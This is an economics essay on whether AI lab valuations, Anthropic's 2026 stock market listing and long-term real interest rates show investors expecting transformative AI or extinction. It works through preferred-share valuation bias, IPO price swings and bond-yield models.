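A private company can sell shares to the investors who value it most highly. Suppose ten investors with $10 billion each value a lab at $340 billion, $360 billion and so on up to $520 billion. Their average valuation is $430 billion. If the lab needs money from only one of them, it can get a valuation of about $500 billion, because the most optimistic investor has to outbid the second most optimistic. The other eight can't sell short, so their lower valuations don't affect the price. But if the lab needs money from five of them,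 it can't get a valuation above $440 billion. The upward bias from selling to optimists should therefore be smaller in a giant funding round than in a small one, unless much of the money comes from suppliers with other reasons to invest.

New investors also often get shares with better terms than other shareholders have. Suppose a new investor puts $10 billion into a lab that will be sold for either $500 billion or $200 billion, with equal odds, and has the right to take back that $10 billion before anyone else is paid. The investor gets $10 billion in both cases, so $10 billion is a fair price if we ignore interest. But the company is worth only $350 billion on average. The $500 billion headline valuation is 43% too high because it is calculated as if every share had the same protection.

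William Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured this effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They used legal filings to find the terms of each class of share at 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, and valued each class separately. The reported valuations averaged 48% above their estimates of fair value, and were more than double the estimate at 14 companies. Ordinary shares, which had none of the protections, were overvalued by 56%. By these estimates, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

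One of their cases is the payments company Square. In 2014 it sold shares at $15.46 each, for a headline valuation of $6 billion, and promised the buyers at least $18.56 worth of stock for each share if it went public. It went public a year later at $9 a share. The buyers received extra shares worth about $93 million, and ordinary shareholders received none.

Dividing every AI lab's valuation by 1.48 would be a mistake, because investors' protections differ between funding rounds and the estimates depend on a model of how much a company's value might change. The right to get one's money back is also worth less when a company is unlikely to be sold for less than the investor paid.

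Other forces make private valuations too low. An investor who can't sell for years will usually demand a discount. Most of the public can't invest at all, and companies often restrict private share sales. One reason for these restrictions, according to a reader's comment on the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, is that a US company with more than 2,000 shareholders has to start publishing reports as if it were listed.

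These limits can leave buyers willing to pay more than the official price. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that private trading in July 2026 implied a value of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic, a quarter more than in its May funding round, but that almost nobody was selling. Augment, a firm that deals in private shares, estimated the value at about $1.4 trillion for the second quarter. The two estimates were made within weeks of each other but differ by $200 billion, a sign that they rest on few trades.

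### Why the labs' valuations rose

| Date | Lab | Headline valuation | Who led or supplied most of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $300 billion | SoftBank |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $183 billion | ICONIQ, with Fidelity and Lightspeed |
| October 2025 | OpenAI (sale of staff shares) | $500 billion | Thrive Capital, SoftBank and others |
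| February 2026 | Anthropic | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion | Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia, with GIC and others |

SoftBank is the clearest example of AI-optimist capital in the table. Its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders in 2024 that superintelligence was about ten years away. Two partners at Sequoia said in January 2026 that general AI had already arrived, but they meant AI agents that can work things out for themselves, a much weaker standard than 30% growth. Most of the other leaders are growth investors and asset managers who back many kinds of company. Amazon and Nvidia sell to the labs they invest in.

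Some early backers also saw Anthropic as an ordinary risky start-up. In April 2024 the venture firm Bessemer warned in a memo that it could lose some or all of its money if Anthropic missed its targets, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026).

Anthropic's valuation rose almost 16-fold between March 2025 and May 2026, while OpenAI's nearly tripled in a year. If investors had mainly been revising their forecasts of transformative AI, the two valuations should have risen by more similar multiples. Anthropic's share of the two labs' combined value went from 17% to 53%, so much of its gain came from doing better than its main rival. An analyst who tracked only Anthropic would have greatly overestimated how much investors' view of AI had changed.

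Revenue growth explains most of the rest. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. On both dates, the company's most recent valuation was about 20 times its annualized revenue. Investors had set the earlier valuation in September 2025, when revenue was lower, so if anything they were paying less per dollar of revenue by May. They still had to believe that the revenue would last, but they didn't need to become more optimistic about transformative AI.

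### Anthropic's listing

Two days before it listed, Anthropic expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Demand was strong enough for it to sell 1.127 billion shares at $83, raising $93.5 billion in the public offering (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders supplied only 2% of those shares. The private sale to Anthropic's suppliers added $26.0 billion.

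Trading began on November 19. The shares opened at $111.50 and briefly reached $114.99, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed at just over $97, 17% above the IPO price, on a day when major US indexes fell to seven-month lows.

Reports of the company's value that week ranged from $1.3 trillion to $1.8 trillion because they used different share prices and counted different shares. The reported values imply about 13.4 billion shares already issued, or 18.1 billion "fully diluted", which includes shares that staff and others may receive later.

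| | At the $83 offer price | At the first-day close of about $97 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares already issued | $1.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Fully diluted | $1.5 trillion | $1.76 trillion |

The difference between $1.5 trillion and $1.76 trillion is the 17% gain on the first day of trading. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Becomes World’s 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (2026) rounds the higher figure to $1.8 trillion, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) reports $1.3 trillion because it uses the lower share count. The fully diluted value is better for judging what investors expect, because future profits will be divided among all the shares it counts.

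The first-day gain did not last. The shares closed at $88.91 on Friday, after a week in which the Nasdaq index lost 10%. On Tuesday, November 24, they fell as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91, below the offer price, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. The low for the week was $73.85. On Monday, November 30, the shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

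Anthropic's share price passed $122 during trading on December 3, valuing the company at nearly $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). It closed up 8.3% at a record high, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). Together, the reports imply a close of about $121, 64% above the previous week's low.

### Had private investors overpaid?

The listing allows a rough check on the private valuations. Forge's *Anthropic stock* gives a price of $589.01 a share for the May round. At a valuation of $965 billion, that price implies about 1.6 billion shares. A ten-for-one split, plus the 1.4 billion new shares in the November sales, would bring the total close to 18.1 billion. If that is what happened, the May investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, compared with $83.

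Investors who bought in May were 41% ahead at the offer price and still 25% ahead at the November low, and their money had doubled by December 3. So public investors did not think the May price was too high, even after months of falling chip shares. But people who bought privately at a price implying a $1.4 trillion valuation, equivalent to about $85 a share, were losing money on November 24.

However, this tests private investors' judgment against other investors' judgment, not against the profits Anthropic will eventually make. The float was only about 8.4% of the company, and theory predicts that keen buyers will set the price when the float is small. According to Stan, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Hedge funds that missed the offering bought at the opening price of $111.50 and were down 27% by the close on November 24, but they were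 ahead again nine days later.

Doubters had more influence after the listing than before it. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reports that traders exchanged almost 500,000 options contracts by noon on November 24, some betting on further losses and others on a rebound. An analyst quoted in Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) called the drop "the real price discovery". If so, the rebound was presumably price discovery too, even though the two prices were very different and came in under two weeks.

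### How to read the losses

Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about three times its revenue in that period. Most of this was an accounting loss. Mowshowitz explains that the company had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares, and had to record a loss as those shares became more valuable. For example, if a lab issues notes that convert into $10 billion of shares, and the shares triple in value, it records a $20 billion loss without paying any cash. Investors' growing optimism therefore increased the reported loss.

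The operating results are a better guide. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third after spending $5 billion on short-term computing power. The loss was about 3% of revenue. Revenue growth also slowed. Revenue more than doubled from a reported $4.8 billion in the first quarter to about $11.4 billion in the second, then grew by about half to $17.0 billion in the third.

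This business can justify a very high price without transformative AI if it keeps growing. Suppose that in five years investors will pay 20 times Anthropic's yearly profit, that they require a return of 15% a year until then, and that the company issues no more shares. The table shows how much revenue Anthropic would need by then.

| Share price | Fully diluted value | Yearly revenue needed if profit is 30% of revenue | If profit is 15% |
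|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (November low) | $1.33 trillion | $450 billion | $890 billion |
| $83 (offer price) | $1.5 trillion | $500 billion | $1.0 trillion |
| $121 (December 3) | $2.2 trillion | $740 billion | $1.5 trillion |

Reaching revenue of $500 billion, more than seven times the current rate, would require growth of about 49% a year. That is very fast for a company this size, but $500 billion is still less than half a percent of the world's current annual output. So an investor could pay $83 while expecting the economy to grow at its usual pace.

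### What the valuations depend on besides transformative AI

To earn $500 billion a year, Anthropic would need a market share of between 28% and 42%, based on Bain's estimate that today's uses of AI could produce $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion by 2031. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI could be fleeting, especially as Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out.

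The labs also have different customers. Businesses provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and PitchBook (2026) estimated that existing customers were spending at least 40% more than a year earlier. OpenAI relies more on individual ChatGPT subscribers, who can cancel at any time. Its revenue was flat in the autumn of 2026 while Anthropic's was still growing, so a fall in OpenAI's value might only mean that customers were switching.

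Even the revenue figures are hard to compare. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $20, one lab might report $100 of revenue and another $80. Futurum Group notes that Anthropic uses the method that gives the higher number.

Margins depend heavily on the cost of computing. Anthropic earned $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing power in the third quarter, up from 68 cents a year earlier. Computing therefore took 58% of revenue, which left 42% for staff, other costs and profit. A 30% margin would be difficult at that level, so the $83 price implies cheaper computing or higher prices for customers. The company's long-term commitments to buy computing power add to the risk.

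Regulation can raise a lab's value while delaying transformative AI. AiSeek notes that Anthropic's late-November rebound coincided with a debate about slowing some AI development. A slowdown that applied to every lab would delay the technology, but it could also reduce spending and protect the leading labs from new competitors, so their shares might rise. A slowdown that applied only to Anthropic would probably lower its shares.

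It is also unclear how much of the gains from a transformation shareholders would receive. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose most of the board. If a share would be worth $60 in an ordinary future and $660 in a transformed one, a price of $83 implies a 3.8% chance of transformation. If investors expect the company to give away enough of its windfall to cut the $660 to $360, the same price implies a chance of nearly 8%.

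### SpaceX as a comparison

SpaceX's listing in June 2026 is even harder to interpret because the company already had a successful rocket business, as Tangermann (2026) points out in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*. The listing raised $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion in the end, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The offer price valued SpaceX at $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which is easy to confuse with Anthropic's $1.76 trillion.

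An analyst has to subtract the value of the rocket and satellite business before inferring anything about AI. Investors paid $765 billion for the AI part if that business is worth $1 trillion, but $365 billion if it is worth $1.4 trillion. The apparent market value of xAI could therefore roughly halve or double depending on how the analyst values the rockets and satellites.

Part of SpaceX's AI revenue is also Anthropic's spending. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that, according to SpaceX's filing, Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for computing power from its rival xAI. The payments show that computing power was scarce, but not that customers wanted xAI's own models. If Anthropic's investors became less willing to fund it, both companies' shares could fall, and an analyst might count the two falls as separate pieces of news.

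### Why a listing reveals little about timelines

With the $60 and $660 values above, Anthropic's price implied a 2.3% chance of transformation at the November low and about 10% on December 3. Informed opinion about the long-term future of the economy probably did not change that much in under two weeks. Much of the price increase could have come from short-term demand for scarce shares, or from a better outlook for ordinary profits, which would raise the $60 value.

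An AI lab's stock market listing is likely to succeed in many futures without transformative AI, since fast-growing revenue is enough to attract buyers. Suppose the listing has a 70% chance of success if transformative AI will arrive by 2035 and a 60% chance if it won't. Someone who starts with a 10% forecast of arrival by 2035 should raise it to only 11.5% after a success.

By the same arithmetic, a failed offering should lower the forecast from 10% to 7.7%. Anthropic listed during the Nasdaq's worst week since early 2020, just after Nvidia's chief executive had resigned in a scandal. If the offering had failed, nervous markets would have been an obvious explanation. Investors might also have stayed away because they preferred a rival lab or doubted that shareholders would see much of the profit. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, and its reception will be more informative if Anthropic's shares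 don't move in the opposite direction. If both labs' shares fell together while interest rates and other companies' shares held steady, that would be better evidence of declining faith in AI, though it could still mean only that competition had cut the labs' margins.

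## What long-term interest rates should show

Unlike a share, a government bond pays the same amount whichever company keeps the profits from AI, so its price depends mostly on how much people value future money compared with money now. Chow and colleagues argue that people would value future money less if they expected either explosive growth or human extinction. Either expectation should therefore raise long-term real yields, the returns on bonds after inflation.

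### Where the rule comes from

Suppose someone is deciding whether to put one more dollar into a bond with a real yield of r that matures in T years. By then, the dollar will have grown to e^(rT) dollars. Three things make those future dollars worth less to the saver than dollars today:

- Impatience reduces their value at a rate ρ each year.
- A yearly chance δ of extinction reduces it further, because the saver may not be there to spend them.
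- If the saver's consumption grows at a rate g, each extra dollar matters less, at a rate γg.

The curvature γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1, someone who is twice as rich values it half as much. People adjust their saving until a dollar saved is worth the same as a dollar spent today:

e^(rT) × e^(−ρT) × e^(−δT) × e^(−γgT) = 1

This holds only if the exponents add up to zero, so

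r = ρ + γg + δ

With impatience of 1%, curvature of one, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the yield is 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%. If growth stayed at 2%, a 2% yearly chance of extinction would raise the yield from 3% to 5%. People who expect to become very rich or to die have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher yields to attract savings.

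Uncertainty about growth lowers the yield, because people save more to protect themselves against bad years. At a curvature of one, the formula subtracts half the variance of growth. This is only 0.02 percentage points if growth typically varies by two points from year to year, but 0.5 if it varies by ten.

The growth part of the rule also assumes that an extra dollar is worth less to people as they get richer. That might not hold if AI keeps inventing things worth buying, or if people care only about being richer than their neighbors. A reply quoted under *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* argues that new goods have historically slowed this decline in value without stopping it. Neither exception affects the extinction part. In some models, AI lowers interest rates by changing who has the money to save.

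### Why a modest chance barely shows

Now suppose growth might jump to 30% after ten years, and otherwise stays at 2% forever. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth $40.66 today if nothing changes, but only 15 cents if the jump happens. With a 10% chance of the jump, it is worth

0.9 × $40.66 + 0.1 × $0.15 = $36.61

which is a yield of about 3.35%. It would be a mistake to average the yields instead. The yield with a certain jump is 21.7%, so that method would give almost 4.9%. Investors average what the bond is worth to them, and nearly all of its worth comes from the world in which nothing changes.

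| Chance of the event after ten years | 30-year yield if the event is 30% growth | 30-year yield if the event is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.35% | 3.35% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% | 10.7% |

The columns are almost identical because a bond's payout would be of little use to people in an economy transformed by AI and of no use to people killed by it. Yields can therefore reflect the risk of extinction, which share prices do not, but they cannot show whether investors expect extinction or abundance.

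The exact curvature also has little effect on the yield. At a curvature of one half, a 10% chance of the jump adds 0.33 points instead of 0.35.

In their original essay, Chow and colleagues used a fuller model, in which transformative AI might arrive in any year. A 10% chance by 2043 raised the 30-year yield by half a percentage point, and a 20% chance raised it by 1.1 points. Timelines based on AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasts, with a 45% chance by 2043, raised it by about three points. A 50% chance by 2027, with the same yearly chance afterwards, raised it by 13 points. Real yields in their data had never gone above 5%, so they concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the shortest timelines.

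The assumption of "the same yearly chance afterwards" matters because a 50% chance every five years leaves only a 1 in 64 chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive within 30 years. Someone might instead think it has a 50% chance of arriving within five years but, if current methods fail, won't arrive for generations. By the arithmetic in the table, that belief implies a yield of only about 5.3%. Low yields are therefore strong evidence against a market forecast of near-certain transformation within 30 years, weaker evidence against a forecast of 50%, and almost no evidence against a forecast of 10%.

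A 30-year yield also gives little information about when the jump would come. With a 50% chance of the jump, the yield is 5.3% if the jump comes after ten years and 5.1% if it comes after 20. An analyst has to compare maturities to estimate the date, because the 20-year yield would be about 6.2% in the first case and 3% in the second.

### Evidence from other countries

The rule is standard theory, but economists have struggled to find it in the data. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper finds that, across countries, medium-term real rates are higher when people expect faster growth and when faster growth follows. Earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of expected inflation, found a modest or negative relationship.

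In the November 2023 version of their paper, Chow and colleagues compared ten-year growth forecasts from surveys covering 89 countries with two measures of real interest rates. One came from inflation-protected bonds, and the other from ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53.

The direction was consistent, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. The paper left out cases where expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys, because the data around those times were noisy. Applying the result to a jump from 2% to 30% growth therefore means extrapolating to a change more than fifty times as large as any the paper included.

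The paper relies on studies of individuals for its argument about extinction. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. However, people who expect only their own early death may still save for their children, a reason that disappears if they expect everyone to die.

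### How small the optimists are in the bond market

Chow and colleagues put privately held US Treasury debt at about $17 trillion in early 2023. This includes bonds held by foreign governments, pension funds, insurers, banks and households, but excludes those owned by the Federal Reserve and the US government's own trust funds. Inflation-protected bonds make up roughly a tenth of the total or less, but their prices are tied to those of ordinary Treasuries because large investors can switch between the two.

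AI optimists have little capital by comparison. At its reported peak, Situational Awareness's $45 billion equaled less than 0.3% of the $17 trillion. Anthropic's founders held shares worth about $140 billion at the listing price, which equaled about 0.8%, but they can't easily sell them to bet on bonds. In the earlier betting example, optimists with 5% of the money raised the wealth-weighted belief from 5% to 7.75%. If bond investors' beliefs combined in the same way, that increase would add about a tenth of a percentage point to the 30-year yield. Optimists would need about $850 billion in the bond market, or 5% of the $17 trillion, to have that effect.

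Optimists could use leverage to bet more than they own, but long-term yields are probably still the market price that their bets distort least. However, yields respond so weakly to a modest chance of transformative AI that ordinary events can easily hide the effect. The 30-year real yield rose from 2.43% on February 27, 2026 to 2.78% on March 27, according to Convex Trade's *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026). That one-month rise of 0.35 percentage points equals the full effect of a 10% chance of transformative AI in the table.

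### Would a believer bet on bonds?

If yields are too low, someone should be able to profit by betting that they will rise. Chow and colleagues estimated how much. The average Treasury bond loses about 4% of its value when yields rise by one point, so a three-point rise would cost bondholders about 12% of $17 trillion, or $2 trillion. Bonds with over ten years left account for slightly more than half of that sensitivity, so the loss would be about $1 trillion if only long-term yields rose. They found it hard to believe that professional investors would pass up so much profit.

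Critics replied that believers can't collect the profit from betting against bonds. A ticket that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives would be worthless to its owner, who by then will be either dead or too rich to care. Nobody who understands this would buy the ticket the day before AI arrives, so nobody would buy it two days before either, since they couldn't resell it. A bet against bonds has the same weakness unless yields rise while money still matters. That requires millions of ordinary savers to notice what is coming and save less. The believer is therefore betting on how soon other people will notice, as well as on AI.

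The three economists answered that this objection would apply to any bet against a market price, since such a bet pays off only if other people eventually agree, and investors make these bets all the time. But most of those bets are settled by something like a profit report or a takeover, and the winner can spend the money afterwards. With transformative AI, the event that settles the bet may also make the winnings useless. The essay's more persuasive answer is that this problem, like Yudkowsky's objection about extinction, matters only if the transition is sudden.

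Chow and colleagues also point out that a believer can gain without waiting for the market to correct. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year can borrow $10 today at zero interest and expect to repay only $5 on average. Borrowing is attractive to that person at any interest rate below 100%. The essay suggests that philanthropists who expect transformative AI soon should borrow now to pay for AI safety work.

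This is sound advice for a believer, but following it would do little to correct yields. If 100,000 believers each borrowed $500,000, the total would be $50 billion, about 0.3% of the Treasury market. Few lenders would offer them 30-year loans at close to the government's rate.

Believers may also have better uses for their money. The essay mentions that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had publicly described betting against 30-year government bonds. It also thanks Leopold Aschenbrenner for comments, so he presumably knew the argument well. But his fund's known bets were mostly on shares, where the possible gains were much larger. If most believers make the same choice, yields will reflect little of their information, whether it is good or bad.

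### Do bondholders think about AI at all?

One commenter on the essay doubted that bond traders had estimated the probability of transformative AI at all. The commenter argued that prices combine traders' views, so they can't include a forecast that nobody with enough money has made. Someone replied that many employees of the trading firm Jane Street read LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Another answered that Jane Street doesn't make bets on interest rates that last for years, so an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

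The commenters also argued over whether markets had been slow to react to Covid-19. American shares began to crash on February 20, 2020, nearly four weeks after a post on the Effective Altruism Forum had warned about the virus. Another commenter defended the market, noting that February 21 was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases. Even measured from the forum post, investors were only a few weeks late. But they had daily case counts to check their views against, while bondholders have no comparably clear evidence of whether a 30-year forecast of AI is going wrong.

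The claim that bondholders ignore AI has become harder to defend since 2023. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) describes a public debate among Federal Reserve officials about how AI affects interest rates. But that debate is mostly about productivity. A bond manager can follow it closely without considering 30% growth or extinction, and would then price bonds as if the chance of either were zero.

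### The path of real yields since January 2023

The 30-year real yield rose from below zero at the start of 2022 to 1.6% at the end of that year. It had reached about 2.57% by June 23, 2025, according to Enna's *Let's take the long view on real yields* (2025), and was 2.61% in mid-December, according to Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2025). After swinging in early 2026, it rose to 3.05% in mid-July, which Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields Boring but Valuable* (2026) describes as the highest level since the Treasury reintroduced 30-year inflation-protected bonds in 2010.

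At an auction on August 20, investors bought 30-year Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest auction yield since October 2001, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The yield on ordinary ten-year Treasuries was still about 5% in early December, so long-term real yields had probably not fallen far.

If the 1.6% yield reflected no belief in transformative AI, and AI caused the entire 1.45-point rise to 3.05%, the arithmetic behind the table gives a 35% chance of transformation well before the bond matures. But this result depends almost entirely on what the yield would be without that belief. Chow and colleagues' model estimates that it would be 2.8%, which implies a 7% chance. The 3% from the worked example implies a 1.5% chance.

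### What else could have raised yields

Inflation is one possible explanation, and Tipswatch attributes most of the rise in 2026 to an inflation shock. Higher expected inflation alone should raise ordinary yields but not real ones, because inflation-protected bonds already compensate their owners for it. But the 30-year ordinary yield, which peaked at 5.27% in the summer, closely followed the real yield, as DoubleLine's *The Parallel Rise in Real and Nominal Yields* (2026) points out. Inflation could still have raised real yields if investors expected the Federal Reserve to respond with higher interest rates. In March, Halperin similarly called monetary policy the probable cause of the rise since the pandemic.

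Expectations of somewhat faster growth may also have contributed to the rise in yields. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) reports that forecasters' median estimate of productivity growth over the next ten years rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026. At a curvature of one, half a point of extra growth adds half a point to the yield, about a third of the rise. These forecasters may well have been thinking of AI, but they did not expect a new industrial revolution.

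Many estimates of the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch tested three explanations for this rise. They used four models that estimate the natural rate daily from bond prices, and added up the changes in those estimates during three-day windows around different kinds of news.

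News about government deficits accounted for only about a fifth of the rise, even with a generous choice of events. The estimates drifted slightly down around Federal Reserve meetings, which was surprising because the same method captures essentially all of the decline in long-term rates before the pandemic. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around releases of major AI models, the opposite of what the rule predicts for good news about AI. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

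The test could easily miss investors who changed their minds gradually. An investor who became convinced about AI by using it at work, or by watching companies spend on data centers, might not trade within a day or so of a model release. The paper also measures the rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, so it would miss most of the effect of a transformation expected in the 2040s. The paper is good evidence that model releases did not drive rates up, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect on rates.

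### Whether the rise vindicates anyone

Anyone who followed the essay's advice and bet against long-term bonds probably made money. A fund of inflation-protected bonds with a 20-year duration, as in the essay's example, would have lost about a quarter of its value by July 2026, before counting interest and inflation adjustments. But the bet would have paid the same even if AI had nothing to do with the rise in interest rates, so the profit is weak evidence that the bettors were right about AI.

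Yields rose too little to fit confident short timelines. Cotra's timelines implied yields about three percentage points higher than in a world without transformative AI, but yields rose by half that, from a level that already looked too low for the model. In March 2026, with the yield at 2.75%, Halperin still thought that interest rates ruled out explosive growth soon. That conclusion also holds at 3.05%, provided it means that investors as a whole don't confidently expect such growth.

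Past growth rates support the same reading. Chow and colleagues fitted a line through the historical data, which they warned against taking seriously, and found that a ten-year real yield of 1.6% predicted average American growth of 2.6% a year. A new ten-year bond sold at a real yield of 2.50% in July 2026, which predicts growth of about 3.5% a year on the same line. That would be excellent growth for the United States over a decade, but it is far below 30%.

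Real yields have also been higher before, and no transformation followed. The 30-year inflation-protected bond yielded as much as 4.40% between 1998 and 2001, according to Real Investment Advice. Few of these bonds existed then, and thin trading exaggerated their price swings. Still, an analyst who used the 3% baseline and attributed the rest of the yield to AI would have inferred a 34% chance of transformation by about 2030.

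## How AI money moves interest rates for other reasons

Long-term real yields rose between 2022 and 2026, as they would if investors were coming to expect transformative AI. But yields fell around the dates when AI labs released new models. Under the rule that links yields to growth and extinction, news of faster AI progress should raise them. Either the releases made investors expect less from AI, or AI affects interest rates in ways the rule leaves out.

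### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi collected 30 release dates for the main models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and December 2025. Of these, 16 were in 2025. They followed Treasury yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 days after it, then repeated this with 15 days on either side. At some maturities, yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release and had not reversed six weeks after it.

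Many of these windows overlap. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI, xAI and Google all released models within a week. Andrews and Farboodi therefore estimated a separate effect for each day before and after a release, and assumed that the effects add up when several windows cover the same day.

Yields also move for many reasons unrelated to AI, so two tests check whether the falls could be due to chance. The first replaces the real release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times, and counts how often the random dates produce a change as large. This test is unreliable if one lab's release prompts another's. The second keeps the release dates and shifts the history of yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. It allows for labs reacting to each other, but it excludes every release after July 7, 2025, because those releases don't have enough later data.

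The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields, corrected for testing many maturities at once. It also splits the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters' median date for general AI moved earlier ("faster") or later ("slower") around the release.

| Releases | Days on either side | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
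| All 30 | 15 | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| All 30 | 30 | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| 17 faster | 15 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 17 faster | 30 | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 slower | 15 | 97.6% | 100% |
| 13 slower | 30 | 74.4% | 100% |

Testing two window lengths makes a chance result more likely. A simple correction is to double the smaller p-value of each pair. For all 30 releases, the corrected values are 7.8% on the first test and 16% on the second. For the releases that brought forecasts forward, they are 1.4% and 6%. So the evidence that yields fall around releases in general is suggestive, and the evidence that they fall around releases that brought forecasts forward is fairly good.

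The size of the forecast change seems to matter too. In the shorter windows, ten-year real yields tended to fall more around releases that brought the Metaculus date forward more (rank correlation 0.61). The correlation was only 0.22 in the longer windows, which could easily be chance.

No single release explains the pattern. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out in March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The collapse was an obvious reason for yields to move, but the results were similar with that release date left out. With certain combinations of two or three dates left out, the analysis still found that yields fell around the faster releases, but the falls were no longer statistically significant.

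Share prices showed no clear response. Nvidia and the S&P 500 mostly moved as they did around random dates, whether the release was faster or slower. Shares are volatile, so the study could have missed a small effect.

Christensen and Rudebusch objected to windows that last for weeks, because unrelated economic news can contaminate them. In their own three-day windows, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by an average of 0.013 percentage points a day, or about one percentage point over 75 days. The long windows are therefore unlikely to have created the result, although the three-day result is only marginally significant. PIMCO, a large bond manager, also found in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that investors' expectations of future rates fell around major releases.

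Three days may sometimes be too short. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, but the large fall in Nvidia's shares that commentators blamed on it came a week later.

### Why the simple reading is hard to believe

Under the usual rule, a yield falls if savers expect slower growth or think that extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering, is less likely. Andrews and Farboodi found that real yields for the period more than ten years ahead, where AI should matter most, fell by about 0.098 points per release. If the fall came entirely from those two extreme outcomes, savers' estimate of their combined yearly probability fell by 0.098 points. If it came entirely from growth, and the curvature is two, expected growth fell by half as much, 0.049 points a year. Greater uncertainty about growth would have lowered yields more at longer horizons, and they found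 no sign of that.

These numbers become implausible when multiplied by 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 points in three years, a period in which professional forecasters raised their estimates of productivity growth. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points, so it must have started at 2.93% or more, which means at least a 59% chance over 30 years. A chance that high would also have added more to the 30-year real yield than the entire 1.6% investors were getting at the end of 2022.

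Separate evidence suggests that a change in extinction risk is not the full explanation. An ordinary bond and an inflation-protected bond that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a lower risk of extinction should raise both prices by the same proportion. But around the releases, long-term ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-protected ones, possibly because investors came to expect less inflation in the long run.

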